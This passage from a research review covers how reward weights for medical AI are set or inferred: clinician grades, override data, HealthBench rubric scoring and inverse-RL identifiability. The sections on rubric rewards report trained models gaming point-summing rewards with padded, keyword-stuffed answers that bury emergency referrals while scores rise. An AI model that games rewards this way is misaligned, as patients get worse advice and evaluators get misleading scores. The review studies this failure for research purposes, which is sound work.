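The language model evidently applied the scale about as well as the clinicians did. But high agreement was likely, because a summary normally makes clear whether the patient died, and that alone separates grades 1 and 2 from the rest. The clinicians also had to use the scale as given, and nobody asked them which of two courses they preferred.

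### Policies trained on the grades

Tan and colleagues trained policies on this reward and on several conventional ones, using the same learning method. They then measured how far each policy's doses were from those the doctors gave, and whether patients did worse when the distance was larger. The table gives the change in each outcome per one-standard-deviation increase in distance, adjusted for age and initial severity.

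| Outcome | Reward from summaries | Reward for survival only | Random doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 0.99 |
| Days without organ support in the first week | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Hours until shock resolved | +7.8 | +5.1 | −4.2 |
| Fluid given per step (mL) | +61 | +18 | +15 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the new reward does about as well as the survival reward on mortality and better on recovery, with less treatment. They found the same pattern in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. They say these results are associations and don't establish cause.

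The last column gives more reason for caution. Random doses contain no medical insight, yet patients whose treatment was further from them came out of shock about four hours sooner, a highly significant result. This is probably because patients who needed no drugs recover quickly and are also far from the random policy. With dose levels from 0 to 4, a random dose is on average 2 levels away from a doctor's dose of 0, but only 1.2 levels away from a dose of 2. In Amsterdam, a greater distance from random doses went with 27% higher odds of death.

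A policy that recommends low doses would have the opposite bias, because the patients whose treatment differed most from its recommendations are those who needed the most treatment. The policy trained on the summaries tended to recommend minimal treatment for milder cases and moderate treatment for severe ones, so this bias could account for part of its advantage. The result for fluids is nearly true by construction, since the more fluid a doctor gives, the further the treatment is from a low recommendation. Adjusting for initial severity doesn't remove the bias if some patients got worse later.

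### Whose preference a grade expresses

The doctor who wrote a discharge summary described one patient without comparing that patient to others. The language model turned the description into a grade by following instructions from Tan and colleagues. Those instructions ranked every death below every survival, including survival with catastrophic brain damage. They also ranked an abrupt death below a prolonged one, though some patients would prefer the abrupt death. These rankings are the researchers' preferences, and nothing in the summaries could have changed them. The summaries had more influence on how survivors were ranked against each other, for example by how far each had recovered.

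The doctors also knew how each case had ended when they wrote about it. This is fine for valuing outcomes, but the program used their grades to reward individual treatment steps. Each grade covers the whole hospital stay, while the reward covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis. If a patient caught a new infection in the second week, the lower grade would count against the fluids given on the first day. Such bad luck should average out over thousands of patients, but differences in severity will not. Unless the measurements fully capture how ill each patient was, the program may learn to penalise high doses, as may have happened in the sepsis study by Raghu and colleagues.

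Hindsight may also affect the wording of the notes. A doctor who knows that the patient died might describe the early signs as more ominous than they seemed at the time. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that notes can be biased, but don't discuss this kind of bias. One test would be to have clinicians grade the same patients from notes written during the first few days, before anyone knew the outcome.

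### Treating overrides of AI advice as preferences

A clinician who rejects an AI system's advice also makes a comparison, before the outcome is known. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose learning from these overrides. They work at Altitude, a company that has such a system in use, but they report no results and say validation is under way.

If the system recommends treatment r and the clinician chooses a′, the proposal counts this as a preference for a′ over r. The clinician may have had other reasons, though, and Singh and colleagues distinguish five:

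- **Context:** the clinician knows something that the system doesn't, such as that the patient isn't taking a prescribed drug.
- **Judgement:** the clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but has no time to act at this visit.
- **Protocol:** a rule of the clinic requires something else.
- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

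Only the second is straightforward evidence about the reward. Singh and colleagues give the example of a drug for heart failure that many primary care clinicians have never started themselves. If 70% of them refer the patient to a cardiologist for that reason, a simple preference model will conclude that referral is better and stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their remedy is to make the reliability term in the Bradley–Terry model depend on the clinician's skill, κ, which runs from 0 to 1 (and has nothing to do with the κ that measures agreement):

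$$P(a' \succ r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a')-R(r)]}}, \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

Whether this works depends on the numbers the designers choose. If answers counted as weighted votes, each of the 30% who accept the advice would have to count more than 2.3 times as much as each of the other 70% to outvote them.

Measuring clinicians' skill is the greater difficulty. The program would rate clinicians as more capable when the current reward model predicts their choices well. A clinician who is right when the model is wrong would therefore get a lower rating and lose influence. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes, but that would bring back all the difficulties of estimating treatment effects from records. They also warn that once the system stops giving a piece of advice, clinicians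 can't accept it, so nobody could learn from the records that dropping it was a mistake.

Overrides avoid hindsight, but they give up one of the main advantages of comparing courses, because they again assume that the clinician chose well.

### Inconsistent, tired and divided raters

In the Bradley–Terry model, answers can be inconsistent, but how inconsistent they are depends only on the difference in total reward between the two courses. Two courses that differ in one respect are probably easier to compare than two that differ in ten, even when the difference in total reward is the same. Each set of outcomes in the Parkinson's study has 13 entries, well above the limit of six to eight facts per case that Bachmann and colleagues cite for paper patients. Giordani and colleagues accept that longer profiles may be too hard to compare in a single judgement.

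At two minutes each, the 225 comparisons in the sepsis simulation would take a clinician seven and a half hours. None of these studies measured fatigue, and simulated clinicians don't get tired, so we don't know how much the quality of answers would fall over a session that long. Repeating a few pairs at the end of a session would be an easy way to find out.

Disagreement between raters is harder to deal with. When clinicians compared chatbot answers in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), their agreement was barely better than chance on overall preference (a Fleiss' κ of 0.048) and somewhat higher on safety (0.184). Clinicians' preferences can also be a poor guide to clinical safety, as *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports from 26,804 comparisons of chatbot answers.

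Pooling the answers hides such disagreement. Suppose half of the raters put a weight of 0.9 on ventilator-free days and the other half 0.1. In the earlier example, the first half would choose course A over course B 85% of the time, and the second half 33%. Together they would choose A 59% of the time, but a single clinician with a slight preference for A might do the same. Giordani and colleagues also model one average clinician, and they suggest adding a separate adjustment for each rater.

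Doctors and patients may disagree too. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues cite an experiment on cholesterol-lowering drugs that compared six features, including how the drug is taken and how often. Patients ranked these two second and third, while healthcare providers ranked them last. This is an argument for using each patient's own answers, as *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* does.

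PiPrO instead learns a single number that sets how much weight the community's view gets relative to the physicians'. Templin and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial cases. The feedback was agreement or disagreement with a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient would keep taking a drug, so the method doesn't use comparisons between courses. Simulated community members responded to every case but sometimes gave the wrong answer at random. Simulated physicians responded to only some cases and were biased towards "yes".

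The learned number shifted away from whichever group was less reliable, as Templin and colleagues intended. But it often gave nearly all the weight to one group, although the predictions were most accurate when the two counted about equally. Even when both groups gave flawless feedback, the learned number gave nearly all the weight to the community. In this simulation each case had one correct answer, and the groups differed only because one or both made mistakes. The patients and providers in the cholesterol experiment could all have been right about the drugs and still have wanted different things, and we can't decide whose wishes should count by measuring who makes fewer mistakes.

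## Physician-written points in rewards for medical language models

A chatbot that answers medical questions also has to meet several goals. It should be accurate, ask for missing facts, send people to hospital when they need to go, and keep its answers short enough to read. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, which requires a single number for the quality of an answer, so they too must decide how much weight to give each goal. They usually do this with a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. A second language model, the judge, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of the points for those criteria.

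### How points become a score

The best-known rubrics belong to HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing language models. According to Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians contributed, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. The physicians wrote criteria for a good reply to each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, excluding 0. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring, an answer gets

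$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where w is a criterion's points and z is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Criteria with negative points describe mistakes, so meeting one lowers the score.

In an invented example, a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining when the baby needs emergency care, 7 for asking the baby's age, 3 for advising fluids and −9 for recommending aspirin. An answer that explains only the emergency signs scores 10/20, or 0.50, and so does one that asks the age and advises fluids but never mentions emergency care. The physician who chose these points has valued explaining the emergency signs the same as asking the age and advising fluids combined, perhaps without noticing.

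HealthBench points are stated weights, the kind that predicted doctors' judgements poorly in the studies of rheumatologists. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the people who set the points gave no transparent reason for weighting one element above another. A point's share of the score also depends on the rubric's total positive points. Five points make up a quarter of the score if that total is 20, but a twentieth if it is 100.

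The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises any conversation's negative score to zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* applies this floor only to the average over all conversations. If developers use the first version as a training reward, adding another dangerous statement to an answer that already scores zero does not lower its reward.

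Points also depend on how the writer divides the criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examined HealthBench Professional, a later set of conversations with clinicians, and classed 29.6% of its criteria as bundles of several requirements. Splitting the bundles into equal parts and regrading the same answers moved scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations. The ranking of the six models tested didn't change, but training depends on small differences between answers to the same question, and such shifts could easily reverse those differences.

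Physicians' rubrics don't agree closely either. In the later experiments of *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians' rubrics typically ranked the same AI-written outputs with a Kendall's τ of about 0.4, so they put roughly 30% of pairs in opposite orders. Many of the outputs were about equally good, so some of these reversals would hardly matter.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a more careful procedure. Clinicians limited each criterion to one behaviour, scored no medical claim twice, and based the weights on clinical importance and the potential harm of an error. These rules prevent accidental double weighting, but the weights are still stated by clinicians rather than learned from their decisions.

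### One overall score instead of a sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical question, working from a reference answer, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In explicit scoring, the judge marks the criteria separately and a formula computes the weighted share that the answer meets. The researchers set the weights by hand:

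| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 |
| Pitfall (avoided) | 0.9 |
| Important | 0.7 |
| Optional | 0.3 |

Under these weights, four optional criteria together outweigh one essential criterion. In implicit scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer one overall score from 1 to 10. This avoids having to choose numerical weights, but makes it impossible to inspect how the judge weighs the criteria.

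Gunjal and colleagues used these rewards to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On HealthBench, training with implicit scoring gave results up to 31% better, in relative terms, than training on a judge's ratings without a rubric. Implicit scoring also did better overall than explicit scoring, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

They then trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. Physicians' criteria led to a score of 34.8%. Criteria from a language model led to 35.9% if it had seen reference answers and 32.0% if it hadn't. The judge gave overall scores in all three cases, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether the physicians' points were good weights.

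The Korean company NAVER repeated the comparison of explicit and implicit scoring while training KMed-31B, a medical model it described in November 2026. Another language model had written the criteria and their weights. After 200 training steps, the results depended on whether long answers were penalised:

| Test | Scoring used in training | Score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Explicit | 56.19 | 3.82 |
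| HealthBench Hard | Implicit | 50.50 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | Explicit | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| HealthBench Professional | Implicit | 64.07 | 53.45 |

HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations from the original set. With explicit scoring, the answers grew to about twice the length and met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% for implicit scoring. NAVER's researchers, who chose implicit scoring, suggest that a judge giving an overall score stops raising it once an answer seems good enough, while a sum rises with every further criterion met.

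The length adjustment is itself a weight, because somebody had to decide how much to lower an answer's score for being long. Explicit scoring would beat implicit scoring only if the penalty were less than about a sixth of its actual size on HealthBench Hard, or about a third on HealthBench Professional. Implicit scoring therefore stays ahead even with quite large changes in the penalty, although NAVER trained most of its configurations only once.

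### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) found that explicit scoring can also damage the advice in an answer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage, which was the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness, which was the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

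When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text. A language model did all the grading, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But two language models that compared the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

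A reward that sums points can favor naming relevant items over making the most important recommendation. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recomputed the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

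The training method makes this worse. It samples several answers to the same question and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. If all the answers meet a criterion, or none does, the criterion has no effect, however many points it is worth. A model that almost never gets the emergency decision right will therefore learn little from the 10 points that decision carries, but it can easily learn to add a reminder about fluids.

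Length alone doesn't explain the damage, since cutting the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that changing the weights didn't help either, but changing how the criteria combine did. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group recovered about a third of the loss. Implicit scoring recovered nearly 40%.

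The proposed method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Meeting isolated criteria adds little credit compared with completing a group. For example, suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets each half of the time, independently. It then meets any two together only a quarter of the time, so improving on the third adds only a quarter of the credit it would add if the other two were always met. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, though the untrained model reached that score partly by giving cautious answers that failed most of the coverage criteria.

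Other developers have seen similar behaviour. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that its models wrote long, repetitive answers to trigger keyword matches, and adds a separate rubric for how much knowledge an answer packs in. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write criteria worth −10 to 10 points after seeing what later happened to each hospital patient. Their trained model scored 84.9% on such rubrics, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5, and its answers were nearly three times as long. They think the reward encouraged it to list every clinical step.

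Physicians themselves don't seem to aim for complete coverage. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases in their Chinese benchmark, each of which has 30 criteria, and other physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.2 of the 30. The physicians may have been short of time, but the lists probably also include much that a doctor wouldn't think worth saying. Rewarding a model for meeting all 30 criteria would then train it to do something that doctors don't do. Zheng and colleagues used this result to set a threshold of 10 criteria, below which an answer gets no credit. They weight all the criteria equally and acknowledge that this ignores how serious each error is.

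### Retraining with different weights

Developers rarely check how much their reward weights matter. In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the next step in unusual cases. They gave correctness a weight of 3, grounding in the evidence 2, and specificity and completeness 1 each. They chose these weights in advance and say they don't know how sensitive the models are to them.

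In *MedCaseAgent*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did run such a test, on a system that writes reports of rare diseases. Its reward has six components, including whether the system covers the patient's facts, places the images properly and finds the published article about the same patient. They retrained the system from the same starting point with each of four sets of weights that kept all six components, and average performance ranged only from 70.65 to 71.68. Dropping the component for finding the article lowered it to 69.83.

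Individual scores changed a little more. One setting tripled the weight on image placement, raised the weight on overall quality by half and halved three other weights. The image score rose from 74.1 to 74.6, and the score for covering the patient's facts fell from 86.3 to 83.3. These effects are small for such large changes in the weights, and Chu and colleagues report only one result per setting. The goals also hardly conflict, since a report can cover every fact and still place its images well. The result is reassuring about this system, but it doesn't show that weights are unimportant when a model must choose between a thorough answer and a clear one.

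### What physicians' choices have contributed

Among the medical systems trained on rubrics here, *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to learning from experts' choices. Three physicians chose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions, and all three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. The physicians' choices matched those of the original users only 60% to 64% of the time, so users' preferences would have been a poor substitute.

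Lyu and colleagues gave the majority choice to GPT-5.1, which drafted criteria to go with it. One physician suggested revisions and another checked the result, repeating this until both accepted the rubric. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. The work took physicians 632 hours, or about five minutes per pair, which is not long for reviewing up to 20 criteria. Training on the results raised a small model's score on HealthBench Hard from 5.2% to 22.9%. Lyu and colleagues also condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles that a language model could use to write criteria for new questions.

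The physicians' choices shaped the criteria, but nobody inferred weights from them. The drafted criteria have descriptions but no points. Each rubric has its own 7 to 20 criteria, and one choice between two answers couldn't determine their weights. The 119 principles are more promising because they recur across pairs. A researcher could mark both answers in every pair against the principles and fit one weight per principle with the Bradley–Terry model, holding out some pairs for testing.

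*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) infers weights from physicians in roughly this way. Eight physicians and six language models analysed nine cases, and the researchers rewrote the analyses in a uniform style. Another 37 physicians then ranked the analyses and scored them on seven qualities, such as the accuracy of the diagnosis and the suitability of the treatment. A Bradley–Terry regression estimated how much each quality counted towards the rankings, and diagnosis counted more than treatment.

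That doesn't necessarily mean physicians care less about treatment. One physician said in an interview that treatment usually follows from the diagnosis. The scores for the two treatment qualities also had a correlation of 0.83 in the pilot study, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate. The researchers used the weights to describe how physicians see language models and did not train a model on them.

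Outside medicine, *PReMISE* (2026) fits a similar regression to 1,000 human choices between answers to see how well scores on each criterion predict them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) asks a language model which of two criteria is more important and derives weights from its replies. These weights predicted people's preferences up to 5.79% better than equal weights did. The paper warns that a language model may not know enough to do this in healthcare and suggests using experts' comparisons instead. The experts would still be stating which criteria are more important rather than choosing between answers.

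Here is where the weights come from in each case:

| System or study | Source of the weights | Inferred from experts' choices? |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians assign points | No |
| Gunjal and colleagues, explicit scoring | A language model assigns labels, researchers set the numbers | No |
| KMed-31B, Nagar and colleagues | A language model assigns them | No |
| Ben Shoham and colleagues, Chu and colleagues | Developers choose them | No |
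| Lyu and colleagues | The drafted criteria have no points | No, but the choices shape the criteria |
| *Not All Criteria Matter* | A language model compares criteria | No |
| *PReMISE* | Regression on people's choices | Yes, but not from physicians |
| *Do I Trust the AI?* | Regression on physicians' rankings | Yes, but not used for training |

Inferring the weights of a medical reward from physicians' choices would also have problems. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians chose between two answers and rated both for harmlessness and accuracy. Differences in length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of their choices than differences in harmlessness and accuracy did. A reward fitted to those choices would probably encourage long, polished answers, much as explicit scoring does. However, the clinicians' preferences were not entirely superficial, since completeness can be clinically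 valuable.

The paper's remedy is to reverse a clinician's choice whenever the rejected answer had the higher rating for harmlessness or accuracy. This works if one answer is better on both. But when one answer is more accurate and the other is less likely to do harm, the rejected answer is always better in one respect, so the rule reverses the choice whichever answer the clinician picked. These pairs could show how clinicians weigh accuracy against harm, but the corrected data would record the opposite of what they chose.

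## What decisions leave undetermined about the weights

Even if a doctor always chose the treatment that best served the doctor's own priorities, and a researcher knew exactly what every treatment would do, the decisions would usually fit many different sets of weights. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether any amount of data could single out one set. More records don't always help, because much depends on which patients are in them.

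### Narrowing the range patient by patient

In the vasopressor example, w is the weight on adequate blood pressure and 1 − w is the weight on avoiding kidney injury. Here are three patients of a doctor who never makes mistakes:

| Patient | Added chance of adequate pressure | Added chance of kidney injury | Break-even w | Doctor's choice | Range of w that still fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Higher dose | 0.25 to 1 |
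| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 | Lower dose | 0.25 to 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Higher dose | 0.45 to 0.67 |

After the first two patients, w could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.67. A thousand more patients like them would leave the range unchanged, because the doctor would treat them the same way under any weight inside it. The third patient's break-even weight falls inside the range, so either choice would cut the range nearly in half.

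If patients' break-even weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the range would shrink to about 0.10 on average after 20 patients and 0.02 after 100. If a hospital only saw patients with break-even weights below 0.25 or above 0.67, the range would never get narrower than 0.42.

The doctor's choice is least reliable for the most informative patients. Under the noisy-choice model, a doctor with a w of 0.50 and an α of 10 would choose the higher dose for patients like the third only 52% of the time, so a single decision would reveal very little.

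### More than two goals

With more components, choosing treatment A over treatment B shows that

$$w\cdot(F_A - F_B) \ge 0$$

where F_A and F_B list the expected total of each component under the two treatments. Each decision rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary through zero. The remaining weights form a cone, since multiplying any of them by a positive number gives another set that fits. With two components the cone is a wedge, and making the weights add up to 1 reduces it to a range like the one in the table.

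Correlated components make this harder. Suppose the reward also includes avoiding loss of blood supply to the gut, and that in every recorded decision the higher dose raised this risk by exactly half as much as it raised the risk of kidney injury. The doctor's choices then depend only on how the weight on pressure compares with the weight on the kidneys plus half the weight on the gut. Weights on pressure, kidneys and gut of 1, 1 and 0, of 1, 0.5 and 1, or of 1, 0 and 2 all lead to the same choice for every recorded patient. Real correlations are rarely this exact, but a strong one leaves a long, thin cone, and chance variation then determines where in that cone the estimate falls. That may be why the weights Yu and colleagues learned for ventilation predicted decisions hardly better than equal weights.

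A trade-off also stays unknown if no recorded decision involved it. If the treatment that was better for blood pressure always shortened the hospital stay too, doctors would choose it under any positive weights, so their records couldn't show how many extra days in hospital the doctors would accept for better blood pressure.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The ambiguity is larger when the reward can take any form. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. To avoid such trivial answers, they proposed choosing the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin, an idea that Abbeel and Ng later built into their search. For the first two patients in the table, this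 rule gives a w of 0.43, at which each of the doctor's choices is better by 0.071. But every other weight between 0.25 and 0.67 explains the choices equally well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites the later objection that margin methods treat the expert's behaviour as clearly better than every alternative.

Rescaling a reward leaves the best policy the same, and so does a less obvious change called *potential shaping*. This assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from s to s′:

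$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that the potential is 10 when blood pressure is adequate and 0 when it is low. Shaping then adds these amounts to whatever the reward was before:

| Blood pressure over the hour | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Low to adequate | +9.9 |
| Stays adequate | −0.1 |
| Adequate to low | −10 |
| Stays low | 0 |

This looks like the reward of someone who cares a lot about reaching the target. But a patient whose pressure becomes adequate at once and stays there earns 9.9 and then loses 0.1 every hour. After discounting, those losses also add up to 9.9, so the total is zero. If the pressure falls again, the −10 cancels whatever is left of the bonus. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, which depends only on the patient's starting state, so the policies keep their order. (If the records stop after a fixed number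 of hours, the potential has to be zero at the end.)

Shaping can also affect a reward with only a few named components. The reward that Yu and colleagues used gives a bonus for coming off the ventilator and a penalty for going back on. Suppose γ is 0.99 and we add 0.099 to that bonus, add 0.100 to that penalty and subtract 0.001 from the reward for staying off. This is potential shaping with a potential of 0.1 for being off the ventilator, so it changes no decisions, apart from effects at the end of the stay. The penalty for going back on rises from 0.02 to 0.12, but a patient can't go back on the ventilator without first coming off it, so the larger bonus offsets the larger penalty. The learned penalty looked too small to reflect a doctor's real view of reintubation, but we couldn't have learned from these decisions how large it should be.

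Rewards for *changes* in a measurement, such as lactate in the vasopressin study, have a similar problem. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 10 for each unit by which lactate rises has the same effect on decisions as an hourly penalty of 0.1 for each unit of lactate in the blood, apart from a term for its level at the end of the stay. The two penalties describe the same priorities even though one weight is a hundred times the other.

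### What each model of behaviour can reveal

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which rewards remain possible under three common assumptions about how the expert decides. It also describes another change that can go unnoticed, which moves reward between a treatment's possible results without changing the average. For example, if a drug works half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 5 for either.

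| Assumption about the expert | What unlimited data would reveal | Changes to the reward that would go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses a best action | Which actions are best in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Noisy-choice model, known α | How all policies rank | Shaping, and moving reward between results |
| Maximum causal entropy, known noise level | How all policies rank | Shaping, and moving reward between results |

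We therefore learn more from a doctor whose mistakes follow a known pattern than from one who makes none. If a doctor gives the higher dose to 73% of patients like the first and 38% of those whose kidneys are already failing, only a w of 0.50 and an α of 10 fit both figures. A doctor who made no mistakes would always give the higher dose to the first group and never to the second, which would show only that w is between 0.25 and 0.60. But the extra precision comes from assuming that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value. If doctors' mistakes follow another pattern, the estimates may be wrong.

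Even when an expert makes no mistakes, their decisions may not be enough to identify all the best actions. If two treatments are equally good and the doctor always gives the same one, nobody can tell from the records that the other was just as good.

When α is unknown, the decisions don't determine the size of the reward either, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling α. If one doctor follows a pattern more closely than another, that doctor may care more about the outcome or may decide more consistently. Skalse and Abate find that assuming the wrong α does not change the ranking of policies, because the fitted reward scales up or down to compensate.

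In the earlier example, assuming an α of 5 instead of 10 moved w from 0.50 to 0.75 because the weights also had to add up to 1. Without that constraint, an α of 5 gives weights of 1 and 1, which is the right ratio. If a researcher fixes both α and the sum of the weights, any error in α distorts the ratio. It's safer to fix one and estimate the other.

More data from the same setting doesn't resolve any of this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two rewards which produce the same behaviour also produce the same data, so no method could distinguish them. With 1,000 states and five treatments, a reward for every combination of state and treatment has 5,000 numbers. Behaviour can determine at most 4,000 of them, because shaping leaves one number free for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is undetermined for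 any state and action that never occur together.

A linear reward has far fewer unknown numbers than an unrestricted one, and Skalse and Abate confirm that restricting the possible rewards can reduce the ambiguity. Under the noisy-choice model, two sets of weights are impossible to tell apart only if the difference between their rewards has no effect on the doctor's choices. Many lists of reward components rule out such a difference, but Yu and colleagues' list doesn't. The restriction also helps only if the doctor's real reward is among those it allows.

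### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate show that the ambiguity is harmless if a program uses the reward in the setting where it was learned and the expert decides as the noisy-choice model assumes. Every reward that fits then ranks the policies in the same order. A hospital that wants recommendations for the same kinds of patient, with the same drugs, may not need to know which reward is true. The ambiguity still matters to anyone who reads the weights as clinicians' priorities.

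A new drug can make it matter for recommendations too. Suppose that a drug raises the chance of adequate pressure by 0.30, spares the kidneys and raises the risk of losing blood supply to the gut by 0.20. The three sets of weights that agreed about every vasopressor dose now disagree:

| Weights on pressure, kidneys and gut | Value of the new drug | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | +0.30 | Give it |
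| 1, 0.5, 1 | +0.10 | Give it |
| 1, 0, 2 | −0.10 | Don't give it |

Even with the same drug, two rewards that have equal averages at one hospital can have different averages at another if its patients respond differently. At a hospital where a drug works half the time, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 10 for failure. At a hospital where the drug works 80% of the time, the averages are 8 and 2. Skalse and Abate give a similar example of an agent moving on a grid. Under both rewards, the agent should go right when its moves are uncertain, but when every move works as intended, it should go left under one of them.

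If the reward were built from a short list of components, the absurd reward in the drug example would be easy to exclude. Success would be worth the same whichever drug achieved it, so doctors' choices between drugs with different success rates would show that they prefer success. A neural network that can reward each combination of state, treatment and result separately need not value success equally across drugs, so the same choices would not exclude the absurd reward.

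Changing the discount factor is also risky. The shaping reward for blood pressure adds up to zero when γ is 0.99. If a designer keeps this reward but lowers γ to 0.90, the hourly losses count for less, and a patient whose pressure becomes adequate at once and stays there earns 9.0 extra points. A program would then pursue adequate pressure for its own sake.

To see how bad such errors can be, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A small distance guarantees that replacing one reward with the other can do little harm. If the way patients respond or the discount factor changes at all, two rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can be up to 1 apart in the new setting, whatever the true reward is. Two rewards that far apart can't both be close to the true one. This is a worst-case result, so a given method may still choose a reward close to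 the true one, but the data don't guarantee that it will.

The ambiguity can affect treatment even when patients and drugs stay the same, if the program has more doses to choose from than the doctors did. Suppose that doctors chose only between the lower and higher vasopressor doses, but a program can choose any dose in between. Let d run from 0 at the lower dose to 1 at the higher one. The dose adds 0.6d − 0.3d² to the first patient's chance of adequate pressure and 0.1d to the chance of kidney injury, which gives the same 0.30 and 0.10 as before when d is 1. The program would choose a d of 0.5 if w were 0.25, and about 0.92 if w were 0.67. Both weights fit the decisions about the first two patients. Because the doctors never chose among the intermediate doses, their records don't show which dose they would want.

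### Fixing a convention and measuring uncertainty

One option is to choose a rule, called a normalisation, that picks a single reward from all those that fit. Making the weights add up to 1 is a simple example. For general rewards, economists often fix the reward of one reference action in every state, usually at zero. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first released in December 2025, extends this to fixing the average reward under a reference policy.

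In the vasopressin study, the reference action could be not giving the drug. An hour without it would then earn the same reward whether the patient was in deep shock or recovering. This is harmless as long as the setting stays the same, because the rest of the reward adjusts to fit the doctors' decisions. But it would be a strange description of what doctors want, and it could lead to bad recommendations for a new drug.

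The paper's main result avoids the problem for some questions. If experts follow a noisy-choice model (here, the causal-entropy version), the logarithm of how often they take each action is itself a reward that fits their behaviour:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. For a doctor who gives the higher dose 73% of the time, the two rewards are log 0.73 = −0.31 and log 0.27 = −1.31. The difference is 1, the same as α times the difference in value in the earlier example. This reward says nothing about blood pressure or kidneys. Even so, it correctly measures how much better one policy is than another by the doctor's own standard, because shaping changes all policies by the same amount.

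Researchers can therefore estimate such differences without deciding which reward is true. The method fits flexible models of how doctors choose and how patients respond, then corrects the result for errors in both. With enough data, this gives valid confidence intervals for comparisons between policies and, once researchers choose a normalisation, for the coefficients of the reward.

These intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of records. The method assumes that the discount factor is known and that the noisy-choice model is right. It also requires every action to have some minimum probability in every state, which is unrealistic where doctors nearly always agree. A weight with a narrow interval could therefore still reflect the normalisation more than what the doctor values.

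### Combining evidence from different settings

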